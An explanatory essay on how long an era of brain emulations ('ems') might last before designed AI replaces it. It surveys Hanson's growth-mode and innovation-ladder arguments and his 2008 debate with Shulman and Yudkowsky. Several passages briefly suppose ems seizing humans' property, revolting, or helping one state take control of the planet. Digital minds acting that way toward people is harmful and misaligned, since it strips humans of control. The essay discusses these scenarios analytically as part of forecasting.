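# How long an era of brain emulations would last before designed AI takes over

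## What an emulation era is and how its length is measured

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular human brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model that processes signals as that brain does, and run it. A good enough copy would think and behave as the person would. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls such a mind an "em". Since the 1990s he has been working out what would happen if ems arrived before any other kind of human-level artificial intelligence, and he concludes that they would soon take nearly all paid work from biological humans.

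An emulation era is the period in which brain emulations (ems) do most of the world's paid mental work. It starts when ems displace humans and, in the usual version, ends when designed AI displaces ems. Designed AI is AI that engineers build or train without copying anyone's brain. Guesses at the era's length range from zero to indefinite, partly because people measure different things.

### How to copy a brain

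In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a technical plan after a 2007 workshop at Oxford. First, a laboratory would scan a brain by preserving it, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging each slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the workshop's consensus was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice and map which cells connect to which.

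Besides the map, engineers need a model of each type of brain cell, which is a rule for how the cell responds to signals. They have to estimate the settings for that rule, such as the strength of a given synapse, from the scan. They also need a computer with enough memory to hold the whole model and enough processing power to run it at a useful speed.

None of this requires a theory of how brains produce intelligence. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained this to the journalist John Horgan by comparing brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. Someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer can watch what it does, guess how it works and write a new version. Or they can write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one, which doesn't require knowing how the program works.

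Sandberg and Bostrom are a little more cautious, saying that researchers would need some understanding, if only to know which data matter. The plan also assumes what they call scale separation, which means that at some level of detail, perhaps the synapse, a simple summary can replace all the finer chemistry without changing what the brain does. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

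Researchers are still far from emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The first human brain emulation is likely in the next few decades but not the next few years, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*.

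What separates an emulation from a good impression of someone is the machinery inside. Zanichelli and colleagues take the case of a language model that engineers have trained on a person's diary. It would reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. But if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output:

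x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to match the outputs within some tolerance, whereas an emulation has to use the same rule f, though it can relabel the states.

This notation also helps explain why ems could do things no human worker can. At any moment the whole mind is a long list of numbers, x. If the operator saves the list and stops applying f, the em pauses, and it can resume a year later with no sense of a gap. If the operator writes the list into a second machine, there are two ems with the same memories, and the two then diverge as their experiences differ (Hanson, 1994, *If Uploads Come First*). An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times.

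Speed works the same way, since an em lives faster on a machine that applies f more often per second. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth to about a million times human speed. On that estimate, one em at 1,000 times human speed, which he calls a kilo-em, costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed. How fast the hardware would actually let ems run is a separate and harder question.

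In economic terms, an emulation era requires only that emulations can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Sandberg and Bostrom list several grades of success, and they distinguish this ability from being conscious and from being the same person as the original.

### Designed AI and the cases in between

Designed AI, also called de novo AI, covers everything from hand-written programs to today's language models. One branch, neuromorphic AI, is closer to emulation because it borrows mechanisms learned from studying brains, without copying any one person. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom describes it as not fully realistic biologically, and expects that work towards emulation would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. If so, laboratories working towards emulation would also be helping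 to build the AI that could end an emulation era or prevent it from starting.

Bostrom's crude emulation, a "distorted human-ish mind" made from an imperfect scan, is harder to classify, as is a faithful em that engineers have since altered. A bet between Hanson and Joshua Fox offers one way to sort such cases. They bet at even odds on whether emulation-based AI or some other kind would dominate first, and agreed on a spectrum that runs from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain to general algorithms of the sort found in AI journals. A system counts as emulation-based if it is nearer the first end. This test is rough, but it classifies most hybrids.

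### Where the era starts and stops

Ems cannot displace anyone until they are cheaper than human workers. That condition does not settle when the era starts, and Hanson has used at least three starting points. In 1994 he put the "dawn" at the point when serious money begins to flow into making ems because their labour is profitable. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he starts the era when an em is as cheap as the median human worker. He gave Horgan a later point, when ems are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs.

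He expects these dates to fall close together because ems are close substitutes for people. A machine very unlike a human may be better value than people in some jobs and worse in others, but an em that is much better value in one office job is probably better value in most. Still, in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he allows about five years for the em revolution and perhaps "a year or two" for the era that follows. If the changeover took anything like five years, the choice of starting date could change the measured length by more than the year or two he gives the era.

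The end of the era is harder to define. The obvious candidate is the arrival of designed AI that can compete with ems on cost as well as ability. Hanson's 1994 essay specifies human-level AI "at competitive hardware costs". A program as able as an em but a hundred times as expensive to run would not put ems out of work.

The same essay describes another way the era could end, without designed AI. People might learn enough about how the brain is organised to change ems substantially, merging separate copies or splitting off parts of minds to work alone. Small edits would not count, since *The Age of Em* already assumes a limited set of useful tweaks. But a worker assembled from pieces of several people is no longer a copy of anyone, so by Hanson's 1994 account the era would be over. On the spectrum used in his bet with Fox, such a worker might still be closer to the emulation end, in which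 case the era would continue.

An em civilisation could also collapse through war or revolution, which would cut the era short regardless of progress in AI. Hanson thinks the civilisation's instability would limit how long retired ems could expect to live.

Hanson told Horgan that the age of em lasts until "the economy changes yet again to something new, I know not what". His figure of a year or two is therefore a forecast of the next great change of any kind, and reading it as a date for designed AI adds a claim he did not make.

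Dominance also needs a threshold. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson predicts, in terms close to a bet, that within the first D doublings of the economy after ems become as cheap as the median worker, there will be a period when more than X% of world income pays for em work. He doesn't give values for D or X, but he says the picture in his book would still be "pretty relevant" even if ems collected only 10% of world income soon after they appeared.

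The choice of X, the share of income that counts as dominance, can change the measured length of the era several times over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ems begin by earning 80% of world income and that their share halves every six months as designed AI improves. The era lasts about four months if dominance means more than half of income, and eighteen months if it means more than 10%. "Most paid mental work" implies a threshold of one half, so anyone who uses a lower threshold will report a longer era from the same history.

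Dominance can also be measured by computing power instead of income. The outcome of the bet with Fox depends on which kind of AI controls more computing power when AI as a whole first controls more than biological humans do, counting human brains as computers. The two measures could give different results. An efficient designed AI might do half of the world's paid work on a tenth of the hardware, which would make it dominant by income but minor by computing power. Because the bet covers a single moment, it can settle which kind of AI leads first, but not for how long.

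### Calendar years and lived years

Objective time is time by the calendar, as biological humans live it. Subjective time is time as an em experiences it. The economy's doubling time is how long it takes to double its output. Two formulas connect them:

objective length = number of doublings × doubling time

subjective length = objective length × speed

Speed here is a multiple of human speed, so it is 1 for a human and 1,000 for a kilo-em.

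If the economy doubles every month, an era of 12 doublings lasts one calendar year, and output grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 12, or 4,096. A kilo-em, running at 1,000 times human speed, would live through 1,000 years if it worked from start to finish. Hanson guesses that an em has a useful career of perhaps a subjective century before it must retire to a slower speed. At kilo-em speed a century takes a little over five weeks, so ten careers would fit end to end into the year. A retired em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience the whole era as slightly less than nine hours.

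An error in the doubling time affects both the objective and subjective lengths, while an error in em speed affects only the subjective length. If the same 12 doublings took two weeks each, the era would last 24 weeks, or about 460 years for a kilo-em. The formulas also assume that growth and em speed are constant, though both would probably vary. If growth sped up or slowed down, the objective length would be the sum of the separate doubling times. *The Age of Em* expects typical em speeds to rise at first and later fall, so the formula for subjective length has to use an average speed over the era.

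In 1994 Hanson wrote that the era might last a long time, "at least subjectively" to ems at the dominant speed, and in 2016 he gave it a year or two. The arithmetic also shows that both can be true of the same era. But the formulas don't give the number of doublings. To estimate that, a forecaster needs some reason to expect the next upheaval after, say, ten doublings rather than two or two hundred.

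There are four main forecasts of how long the era would last. Hanson's best-known forecast is one or two calendar years. Another is that designed AI would follow the first ems within hours or months. Hanson has also argued that ems could stay competitive at many jobs for a long time, with designed AI gaining on them only gradually. The fourth is that designed AI comes first, so there is no emulation era. Metaculus users can estimate the probability that emulation comes first on the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*.

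## Hanson's forecast of a year or two

In *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018, Hanson forecasts that the era of brain emulations, or "ems", would last a year or two. He adds in the *Introduction* and opening chapters that "something even stranger" may follow. During the era, the economy would double about once a month or faster, and a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

The forecast applies only if ems arrive first, which Hanson doesn't claim is certain. In *Age of Em Paperback*, a blog post that includes the preface to the revised edition, he claims at least a 5% chance both that something like ems comes first and that he is mostly right about what happens then.

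Two separate arguments lead to a forecast of roughly a year or two. The historical argument projects the pattern of past economic eras onto the next one, whatever ends it. The ladder argument estimates how much work on designed AI would remain when ems arrived, and how much the economy would grow before researchers finished that work. Both arguments measure time in doublings of the economy and assume that it doubles monthly, which needs its own evidence.

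### The pattern of past eras

Hanson divides human history into foraging, farming and industrial eras. He says the economy grew at a roughly steady rate within each era, and that each new era brought a much faster rate. The table below divides the length of each era by the economy's doubling time to get the number of doublings. The lengths of the farming and industrial eras come from another of his blog posts, *A Post-Em-Era Hint*. The last column shows how long that many doublings would take at one a month.

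| Era | Doubling time | Length | Doublings | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | about 2 million years | about 8 | about 8 months |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 7,000 to 10,000 years | 7 to 10 | 7 to 10 months |
| Industry | 15 years | 160 to 240 years so far | 11 to 16 | 11 to 16 months |

The count for industry is too high, because the economy did not reach a doubling time of 15 years until the twentieth century. Hanson himself counts nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008).

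According to *The Age of Em*, the economy doubled roughly seven to ten times in each past era. If it doubled ten times in the em era, once a month, the era would last ten months. The forecast of "a year or two" allows for slower growth. The book's chapter on past eras gives a doubling time of a few weeks or months, and at five to ten weeks each, ten doublings would take one to two years.

Hanson announced the pattern in June 1998 in a mailing-list message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and worked it out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he wrote that year and revised in 2000. He started from estimates of total world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from population figures. After replacing the oldest figures with newer ones, he had 54 data points running from two million BC to the present. Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to study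 output, and not just population, over such a long period.

His first model adds up several streams of steady growth:

W(t) = A₁ · 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ · 2^(t/T₂) + …

W is world output at time t. Each stream has a doubling time, T, and a starting size set by A. A stream with a short doubling time can stay too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake the others, which is how the model produces a change of era. With four streams, the best fit had doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year stream matches no obvious era. Hanson thought it appeared only because a simple sum cannot describe a change as gradual as the industrial revolution.

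He then tried a formula that allows for both sudden and gradual changes:

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new streams. When a is 1, the formula reduces to the simple sum. A larger value makes the new stream take over more abruptly, and a value close to 0 makes the two blend over a long period. This version needed only three streams, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The last figure is shorter than the 15 years in the historical record because, in this model, the world is still partway through a slow change to fully industrial growth.

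To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one. In the three-stream model, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. If growth sped up by either factor, a 6.3-year doubling time would shrink to 1.3 or 2.3 weeks, and ten doublings would take only three to five months.

The four-stream model gives a much wider range, because it splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups. Its candidates for the next doubling time are about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, so ten doublings could take anywhere from six months to forty years. Hanson prefers the three-stream model, but the two fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%.

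In his 2008 article, Hanson treats the industrial revolution as one jump and puts the past two speed-ups at about 60-fold and 250-fold. Speeding up a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives a doubling every three weeks to three months. (The article itself gives "a week to a month", which fits a 6.3-year doubling time better.) Ten doublings would then take between seven months and two and a half years. Of the three calculations, this one comes closest to "a year or two".

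### How much three eras can support

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls these numbers "clearly fantastic predictions" drawn from "only a few data points", and adds that such trends cannot continue forever.

The paper has the least data on the foraging era, which covers nearly all of the two million years. It gives only two population estimates from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people at the start and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Hanson cites genetic research that could not reject steady exponential growth over the period, which is weaker than evidence that growth was steady.

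A bigger problem is using the number of doublings in past eras to predict when an era will end. Hanson suggests that each faster way of spreading innovations becomes possible only once the economy reaches some minimum size or level of technology. Foragers may have needed dense and reliable food sources before they could settle down and farm, and farmers may have needed a detailed division of labour before specialists could spread ideas by talking to one another. This could explain why the faster eras came later, but not why each threshold should lie seven to ten doublings after the last. In the 2008 article, Hanson says only that the numbers of doublings may be similar "for some as yet unknown reason".

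The industrial era has already lasted past some of the end dates this rule produces. In the three-stream model, an industrial era with as many doublings as farming or foraging would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The four-stream model gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. A rule of thumb based on so few cases can easily be off by several doublings, which would take decades in the industrial era but only months in an em economy that doubled monthly.

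Going further back raises the number of doublings. Hanson sometimes treats the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, with about 16 doublings over 550 million years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, where he estimates that the era after industry would last "a year or so", he also includes the growth of genomes. On his figures, genomes doubled every half billion years from about ten billion years ago, which makes about 19 doublings before brains took over. At one a month, 16 to 19 doublings would take about a year and a half, which fits "a year or two". But treating genomes, brains and economies as the same kind of quantity is a stretch, and Hanson concedes in his paper that brain size doesn't translate directly into output.

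Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and seeing what they predicted for the next hundred years. The four-stream model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold, and it grew 37-fold. The three-stream model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial changeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. The four-stream result is impressive, but industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so the test could not show whether the models can predict a new era or how long one lasts. An era's length depends on both growth rates and timing, and Hanson concluded that the models' estimates of timing are the less reliable.

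The eras may also be partly an artefact of how Hanson describes growth. *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that modern growth came from continuous acceleration and not from a new mode, in which case there would be no separate eras with doublings to count. Hanson compared his models with a hyperbola, a single smoothly accelerating curve, and found an average error of 10% for the hyperbola and less than 2% for his models. His models had an advantage, though, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. The hyperbola's worse defect is that the best-fitting one reaches infinite output in 2004.

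Hanson also claims that each era held a similar total number of people, and he lists this in the book's chapter summaries among the patterns that suggest the emulation era would last a year or two. He estimates that about 20 billion people have been born since 1750, and between 50 and 100 billion in the farming era. He thinks the million or so years before farming held about as many foragers and near-humans as there were farmers. The totals he calls similar therefore differ by up to a factor of five.

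Other counts are less even. In *Acceleration*, the historian David Christian suggests that 70% of all humanity may have lived in the farming era, while Hanson's figures put the share below half. Part of the gap arises because Christian counts foragers across 250,000 years and leaves out the near-humans before them.

Even if the claim is right, it is hard to apply to ems. Hanson expects most ems at any moment to be "spurs", which are copies made for a single short task. If 10 billion ems were working at once, all of them spurs that last ten subjective hours at 1,000 times human speed, each would exist for 36 seconds, and 100 billion, the upper figure for farming, would come and go in six minutes. If the 10 billion ems instead had careers lasting a subjective century, 100 billion careers would take one calendar year. The historical pattern gives no reason to prefer one count over the other.

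If the pattern holds at all, three eras can therefore support a rough range for the length of the emulation era. Seven doublings of three weeks each would take about five months, and 19 doublings of three months each would take nearly five years. Hanson's year or two is a fair summary of that range. The pattern is little help in predicting what would end the era, and designed AI is only one candidate.

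### The ladder of innovation

Hanson addresses designed AI directly in his ladder argument. He made it in reply to critics who think designed AI would follow the first ems within hours, leaving hardly any em era to study.

Hanson observes that today's economy grows mainly through innovation. Output doubles when people across all sectors have become, on average, twice as good at what they do. He assumes that AI research keeps the same pace relative to other fields, so it needs a fixed number of economic doublings to reach human level. Ems would make AI research enormously faster in calendar time, but they would speed up the rest of the economy by the same factor.

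Hanson estimated AI progress using an informal survey he had been running since 2012. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, and in the summer of 2012 he went back to a conference on the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson recounts asking himself what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability the field had covered in twenty years. He guessed 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

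Over the next few years he put the same question to researchers he met, asking each about the subfield they knew best. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates the answers. Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping, Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan said 10% for knowledge representation, and Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. The question didn't fit the solving of constraint problems, where, according to Boi Faltings, programs had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

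By 2016 Hanson was using 5 to 10% in his talks as the typical answer. Progress of 10% every twenty years means 200 years for the whole distance, and 5% means 400. For his example he took the middle value of three centuries:

300 years ÷ 15 years per doubling = 20 doublings

If ems arrive when AI research is halfway there, ten doublings remain. In an economy that doubles every month, those take ten months.

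Hanson also considers whether AI research might outpace the rest of the economy, since researchers could inspect the circuits of emulated brains and experiment with changes to them. He doubts that this would even double the relative pace of AI research, because reading a brain would be like trying to learn programming from someone else's tangled machine code. If it did double the pace, the ten remaining doublings would fall to five.

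Other effects would lengthen the era. AI progress has depended heavily on better computer hardware, and Hanson expected hardware to improve more slowly relative to other areas. An em economy could also grow without innovation, just by building more ems. If half of its growth came from extra ems, the economy would double twice for each rung of the ladder, and the ten rungs would take 20 doublings.

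All of this fits into one formula for the number of doublings, N, between the arrival of ems and the arrival of human-level designed AI:

N = (Y ÷ 15) × (1 − f) × g ÷ s

Y is the number of years AI would need at past rates, f is the fraction of the distance already covered when ems arrive, g is the number of economic doublings per rung, and s is the speed of AI research relative to other innovation. Hanson's main case has Y = 300, f = ½, g = 1 and s = 1, which gives N = 10. Setting s to 2 gives 5, setting g to 2 gives 20, and setting both to 2 gives 10 again.

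The halfway point is an assumption, though it roughly agrees with Hanson's other estimates. He guesses that ems will arrive within about a century. If they took the full hundred years, AI would have had 120 years of progress, counting the twenty that the survey asked about. At 10% per twenty years, it would have covered 60% of the distance and have 80 years to go, or about five doublings. At 5%, it would have covered 30% and have 280 years to go, or about 19 doublings. In his chapter summaries, Hanson says AI would be less than halfway when ems arrive, which fits the slower rate better. Oddly, the formula also implies that the sooner ems arrive, the longer their era lasts, because AI has more of the distance left to cover.

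The answer is very sensitive to Y, and the survey gives only weak support for any value of Y. Hanson had about 15 respondents, largely people he happened to meet. His statement that they saw no acceleration also became less accurate as he added answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that by 2017, four of the nine people who had answered the part about acceleration said progress was speeding up. One was Henry Kautz, who told Hanson in April 2016 that work on language had accelerated noticeably in the previous five years.

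The answers also conflicted with surveys that asked AI researchers for a date. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that these surveys pointed to human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to come from slow subfields or from people who were hard to impress.

AI Impacts later extrapolated from Hanson's survey and a larger one from 2016 that asked a similar question. Hanson's respondents implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020, and the larger group implied 36. Thirty-six years is 2.4 doublings at the old growth rate. If ems arrived halfway through, 1.2 doublings would remain, and the em era would last about five weeks. AI has since advanced far faster than Hanson's respondents implied, so Y should now be much smaller than the value he used.

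The ladder argument in Hanson's main case and the historical argument both arrive at about ten doublings, but their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The historical argument gets ten by counting past growth, while the ladder argument gets it by halving a figure that could easily have been 13 or 27, since 200 years contain about 13 doublings and 400 years about 27. Both arguments also assume a monthly doubling time, so if growth were three times slower, both would be wrong by the same factor.

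### Why Hanson calls this a long era

Hanson thinks ten months is plenty of time for an era worth studying, because most ems would live through it so fast. He limits careers to about a subjective century because minds become less flexible with experience. Jobs also change as the economy grows, and an em that trains for a job wants to finish its career before the job changes beyond recognition. Hanson thinks this means fitting the career into about one doubling of the economy. He told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that this is why a typical office worker might run a thousand times faster than a human.

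An em running about 1,200 times as fast as a human could fit a century-long career into a one-month doubling time. In a talk on the book, Hanson puts the typical speed near 1,000 because slower ems would see their jobs change before they retired, while faster ems would have to live closer together to talk without noticeable delays.

If ems choose their speeds this way, the doubling time drops out of the subjective length of the era:

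speed = career length ÷ doubling time

subjective length = number of doublings × doubling time × speed = number of doublings × career length

Ten doublings would therefore last about ten careers, or a thousand subjective years, whether each doubling took a week or a month. This holds only if hardware is fast enough to run ems at the speed they need. Hanson's range of 5 to 20 doublings would last 500 to 2,000 subjective years, which he considers enough for a great deal of cultural and social change.

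The book goes further and says the era may seem like "several millennia" to typical ems. That is hard to reconcile with its other numbers, since an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience only 2,000 years in two calendar years. A review by the Future of Life Institute, *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), says most ems would experience a thousand years in two calendar years, which implies an average of about 500 times human speed.

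The era is less remarkable when measured by economic change. One doubling per subjective century means growth of about 0.7% per subjective year, compared with about 4.7% a year for an economy that doubles every 15 years. Ems would find their world more stable than people find theirs today, as *The Age of Em* itself notes. A thousand years of em life would contain roughly as much growth as the industrial era has had so far. Whether that counts as a long era depends on whether culture changes with the years people live through or with economic growth, and Hanson's case for a long era relies on the years lived.

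The em era would last a year or two for biological humans but much longer for the ems, and this mismatch worried the economist Bryan Caplan. Hanson had suggested that humans could hope to live as retirees in the em world, with ems leaving their property alone. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing that property. He put the resulting risk at around 40% per calendar year, which implies about 100 em generations a year. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, even if humans survived it.

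### What might come next

If the historical pattern held and growth sped up by another 60 to 250 times from a monthly doubling, the economy of the following era would double every 3 to 12 hours. *The Age of Em* mentions an era "that doubles in hours". Ten doublings at that rate would take between one and five days. In his paper on growth modes, Hanson expects that an economy speeding up this way would run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

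In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson speculates about what the change would consist of. He noticed that roughly the middle of each past era brought two linked innovations, one in calculating and one in communicating. Foragers developed reasoning and language. Farmers developed writing about 5,000 years ago and had mathematics textbooks about 4,000 years ago. The industrial era produced the telegraph and the computer, which both took many decades to go from first ideas to wide use.

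In his account, these innovations didn't change the growth rate of the era they appeared in, but the next era could not have started without them. It is hard to imagine industry without writing and mathematics, or ems without digital computers. He infers that ems might develop a similar pair of innovations during the middle of their era, and that these might make the next era possible.

He offers two candidates. One is a better language for expressing and manipulating brain states, which would let ems share thoughts more directly and use extra hardware to help them think. The other is something like a combinatorial prediction market. In an ordinary prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price is an estimate of its probability. In a combinatorial market, people can also bet on combinations of events, so the market can record how beliefs about one question depend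 on another. Ems might use one to pool what they know on a very wide range of topics.

Hanson calls these "crude speculations" from three data points. Only two of them help with timing, since he says nobody knows when in the forager era reasoning and language appeared. In hindsight, one can also easily find a pair of important innovations in any long period. Choosing fire, printing and the steam engine would have suggested a different pattern.

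Neither candidate is designed AI. A language for brain states is closer to the merging of minds that Hanson described in 1994 as another way the era could end. If something like that came first, the em era could end within the year or two he forecast, while designed AI was still several stages short of the most advanced level.

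## The view that designed AI would follow within hours or months

Some readers accepted Hanson's premise that ems come first but thought a year or two was far too long, because they expected designed AI a few hours later. Hanson calls this the most common objection from people who thought the future he described wasn't strange enough. He doesn't say who made it. In 2008 the researcher Carl Shulman suggested a month, which is the clearest figure from a named critic.

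Critics have given several reasons to expect a short era. Ems could do an enormous amount of AI research in little calendar time. Engineers might also learn how to build minds while copying brains. Or employers might edit ems until nothing recognisably human was left, which would end a human era without designed AI.

### A million researchers at a million times human speed

Hanson sets out the research argument in an extreme form. Once ems are cheap, someone could run a million top AI researchers, each a hundred times as good as an average one, at a million times human speed. By his account, the field has only ever had about a thousand average researchers at work at any one time. If progress is proportional to research effort, the speed-up is:

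(1,000,000 ems × 1,000,000 speed × 100 quality) ÷ 1,000 researchers = 100 billion

Hanson had estimated that AI would take about three more centuries at its past rate of progress. Ems working about 95 billion times faster would finish in a tenth of a second. The reward for developing AI first would supposedly be large enough to pay for all the work.

Hanson replies that nobody could afford it. An em's cost rises with its speed, so a million of these fast ems would cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ones. The economy would have to grow enormously first. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that it starts with enough hardware for 8 billion human-speed ems, about one for each person alive today. It would need about seven doublings to run a trillion, and about fourteen to do so on 1% of its hardware. At one doubling a month, that takes seven to fourteen months, about as long as the whole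 era in Hanson's forecast.

This rules out the tenth of a second, but the critics don't need anything so fast. On their assumptions, three centuries of work by a thousand people comes to 300,000 researcher-years. A million average ems at human speed would finish that work in less than four months, and 260 million would finish it in ten hours. For the same money, a project could run 260 ems at a million times human speed, and each would live through more than 1,100 years in those ten hours. Either version would use only about 3% of the hardware in the example, so cost alone doesn't rule out designed AI within hours.

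Hanson also thinks the factor of 100 for quality is too generous, because a researcher who published far more than their colleagues would not necessarily have done so in another field. But dropping that factor only increases the time from a tenth of a second to ten seconds.

He also argues that ems would speed up every kind of innovation that doesn't have to wait for slow physical processes. Fields that depend moderately on such processes could compensate by spending more. AI research would then speed up only modestly more than everything else, and the economy would still double many times before designed AI arrived. This is a good reply if most fields can keep up. But factories take time to build things however fast their designers think, while AI research is largely thinking and computing, so it could easily be one of the fields that speed up most.

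Hanson's most important objection is to the assumption that progress is proportional to effort. He thinks most useful innovation happens outside formal research, and that adding researchers to a field brings sharply diminishing returns. If so, 260 million ems working for ten hours would achieve much less than a thousand people working for three centuries. The rest of the critics' case is multiplication, so their conclusion depends on the measured returns to research.

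### The 2008 exchange

Shulman made a more modest version of the research argument years before Hanson's book. In November 2008, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expected machine intelligence to take off suddenly, debated ems with Hanson in blog posts and comments.

Hanson described a race between firms in which the leader was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. The leading firm would build a working em, look for cheaper ways to run it, and start selling copies once they cost less than skilled workers. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept them. The economy would settle into a faster growth rate, and within "a few years" growth might speed up again or reach its limits. Based on his own years in AI, Hanson expected redesigning minds to remain very hard.

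Shulman imagined a researcher who could do a hundred years of study in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether Hanson's experience really suggested that this team couldn't build a superhuman AI in a month.

The eight hours of study would require a speed of about 110,000 times human. After that, the team would do about 83 million researcher-years of work in the month, nearly 280 times the 300,000 in Hanson's later example. Running the team would cost as much as running a billion human-speed ems, a thousandth of the cost of the extreme version. An economy that could run 8 billion human-speed ems could run the team from the start, if someone were willing to commit an eighth of the world's hardware.

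Shulman suggested a month as a question, not a forecast, but it was the only figure in the exchange for how long ems would take to build designed AI. Hanson's "few years" referred to the next change in growth of any kind. He set aside the question of designed AI at the time, saying his scenario assumed no other form of machine intelligence. His ladder argument, with its ten doublings, is in effect his answer.

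Yudkowsky gave no figure for how soon designed AI would follow ems. He doubted that ems would put up with being traded like goods for more than a week of human time (about 19 years for an em at 1,000 times human speed), but he was predicting a revolt. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on the kind of takeoff he was known for predicting, gives its typical length as "days, weeks, maybe months". That period begins when a small team already has an unimpressive AI program, which then improves itself. An estimate for an em world would also have to include the time it took to write the program.

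In a second post, Shulman explained how the first successful project might get so much research done. As soon as an em costs less than an engineer's wages, the project can copy its own engineers, who already know the work, instead of hiring. After that, its only shortage is hardware. A government could take over the project and give it a large share of the country's server farms, enough for millions of ems. A firm that wanted to avoid a takeover could quietly earn the money for hardware by having fast ems write games, music and books to sell online.

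He described the process with a simple equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge about em design, measured in researcher-years, and h is the project's hardware. The last term, e(s), is the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can support. As the researchers learn more, each em needs less hardware, so the same hardware supports more researchers and knowledge grows faster. Shulman thought steady growth would require a very specific relationship between e and s. With much less hardware, progress would become very slow, and with ten times as much it would accelerate explosively.

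The equation's prediction depends on how e changes with s. If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. If e rises only with the square root of s, the growth rate keeps falling, however much hardware the project starts with. If e rises faster than s, the growth rate keeps rising until something outside the equation stops it.

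Shulman had no measurements to show which of these was right, but he argued that a project that had just made ems affordable would still be improving quickly. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of very fast AI self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. The shape of e is an assumption of this kind.

The equation is also about making ems better or cheaper, not about replacing them with designed AI. On its own, the process Shulman described would strengthen the ems' hold on the economy. In one of his scenarios, ems loyal to a single state extend its control over the whole planet soon after a few days of building infrastructure, without using designed AI. To shorten the em era, the researchers would have to work on designed AI instead.

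Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. Selling ems would make a firm rich, he said, but other rich investors could pay for research too. Yudkowsky objected that the firm would get its researchers at cost while everyone else paid the market price. Hanson answered that the firm can't rent out an em it keeps for research, so the lost rent is part of the em's cost. If supplying itself gave a firm such an advantage, he added, conglomerates would usually beat smaller firms, and they don't. Shulman replied that only the first firm would know how to make cheap ems, so its money would buy much more research.

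They were arguing about whether one group would pull ahead of everyone else. This matters a great deal for politics but less for how long the era lasts, because a hundred rival firms together could employ as many em researchers as a single firm.

### What AI builders could learn from emulation

Yudkowsky also questioned whether anyone could make ems cheap without learning how to build a mind. Hanson had said engineers would easily find savings of several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky could imagine someone copying a whole bird without understanding flight, but not making the copy a thousand times more efficient without that understanding. Hanson answered that the first em would probably be far more detailed than it needed to be, so engineers could start by leaving things out. Hanson's answer is plausible, but engineers would have to learn which parts of a brain's machinery matter to know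 what they could leave out.

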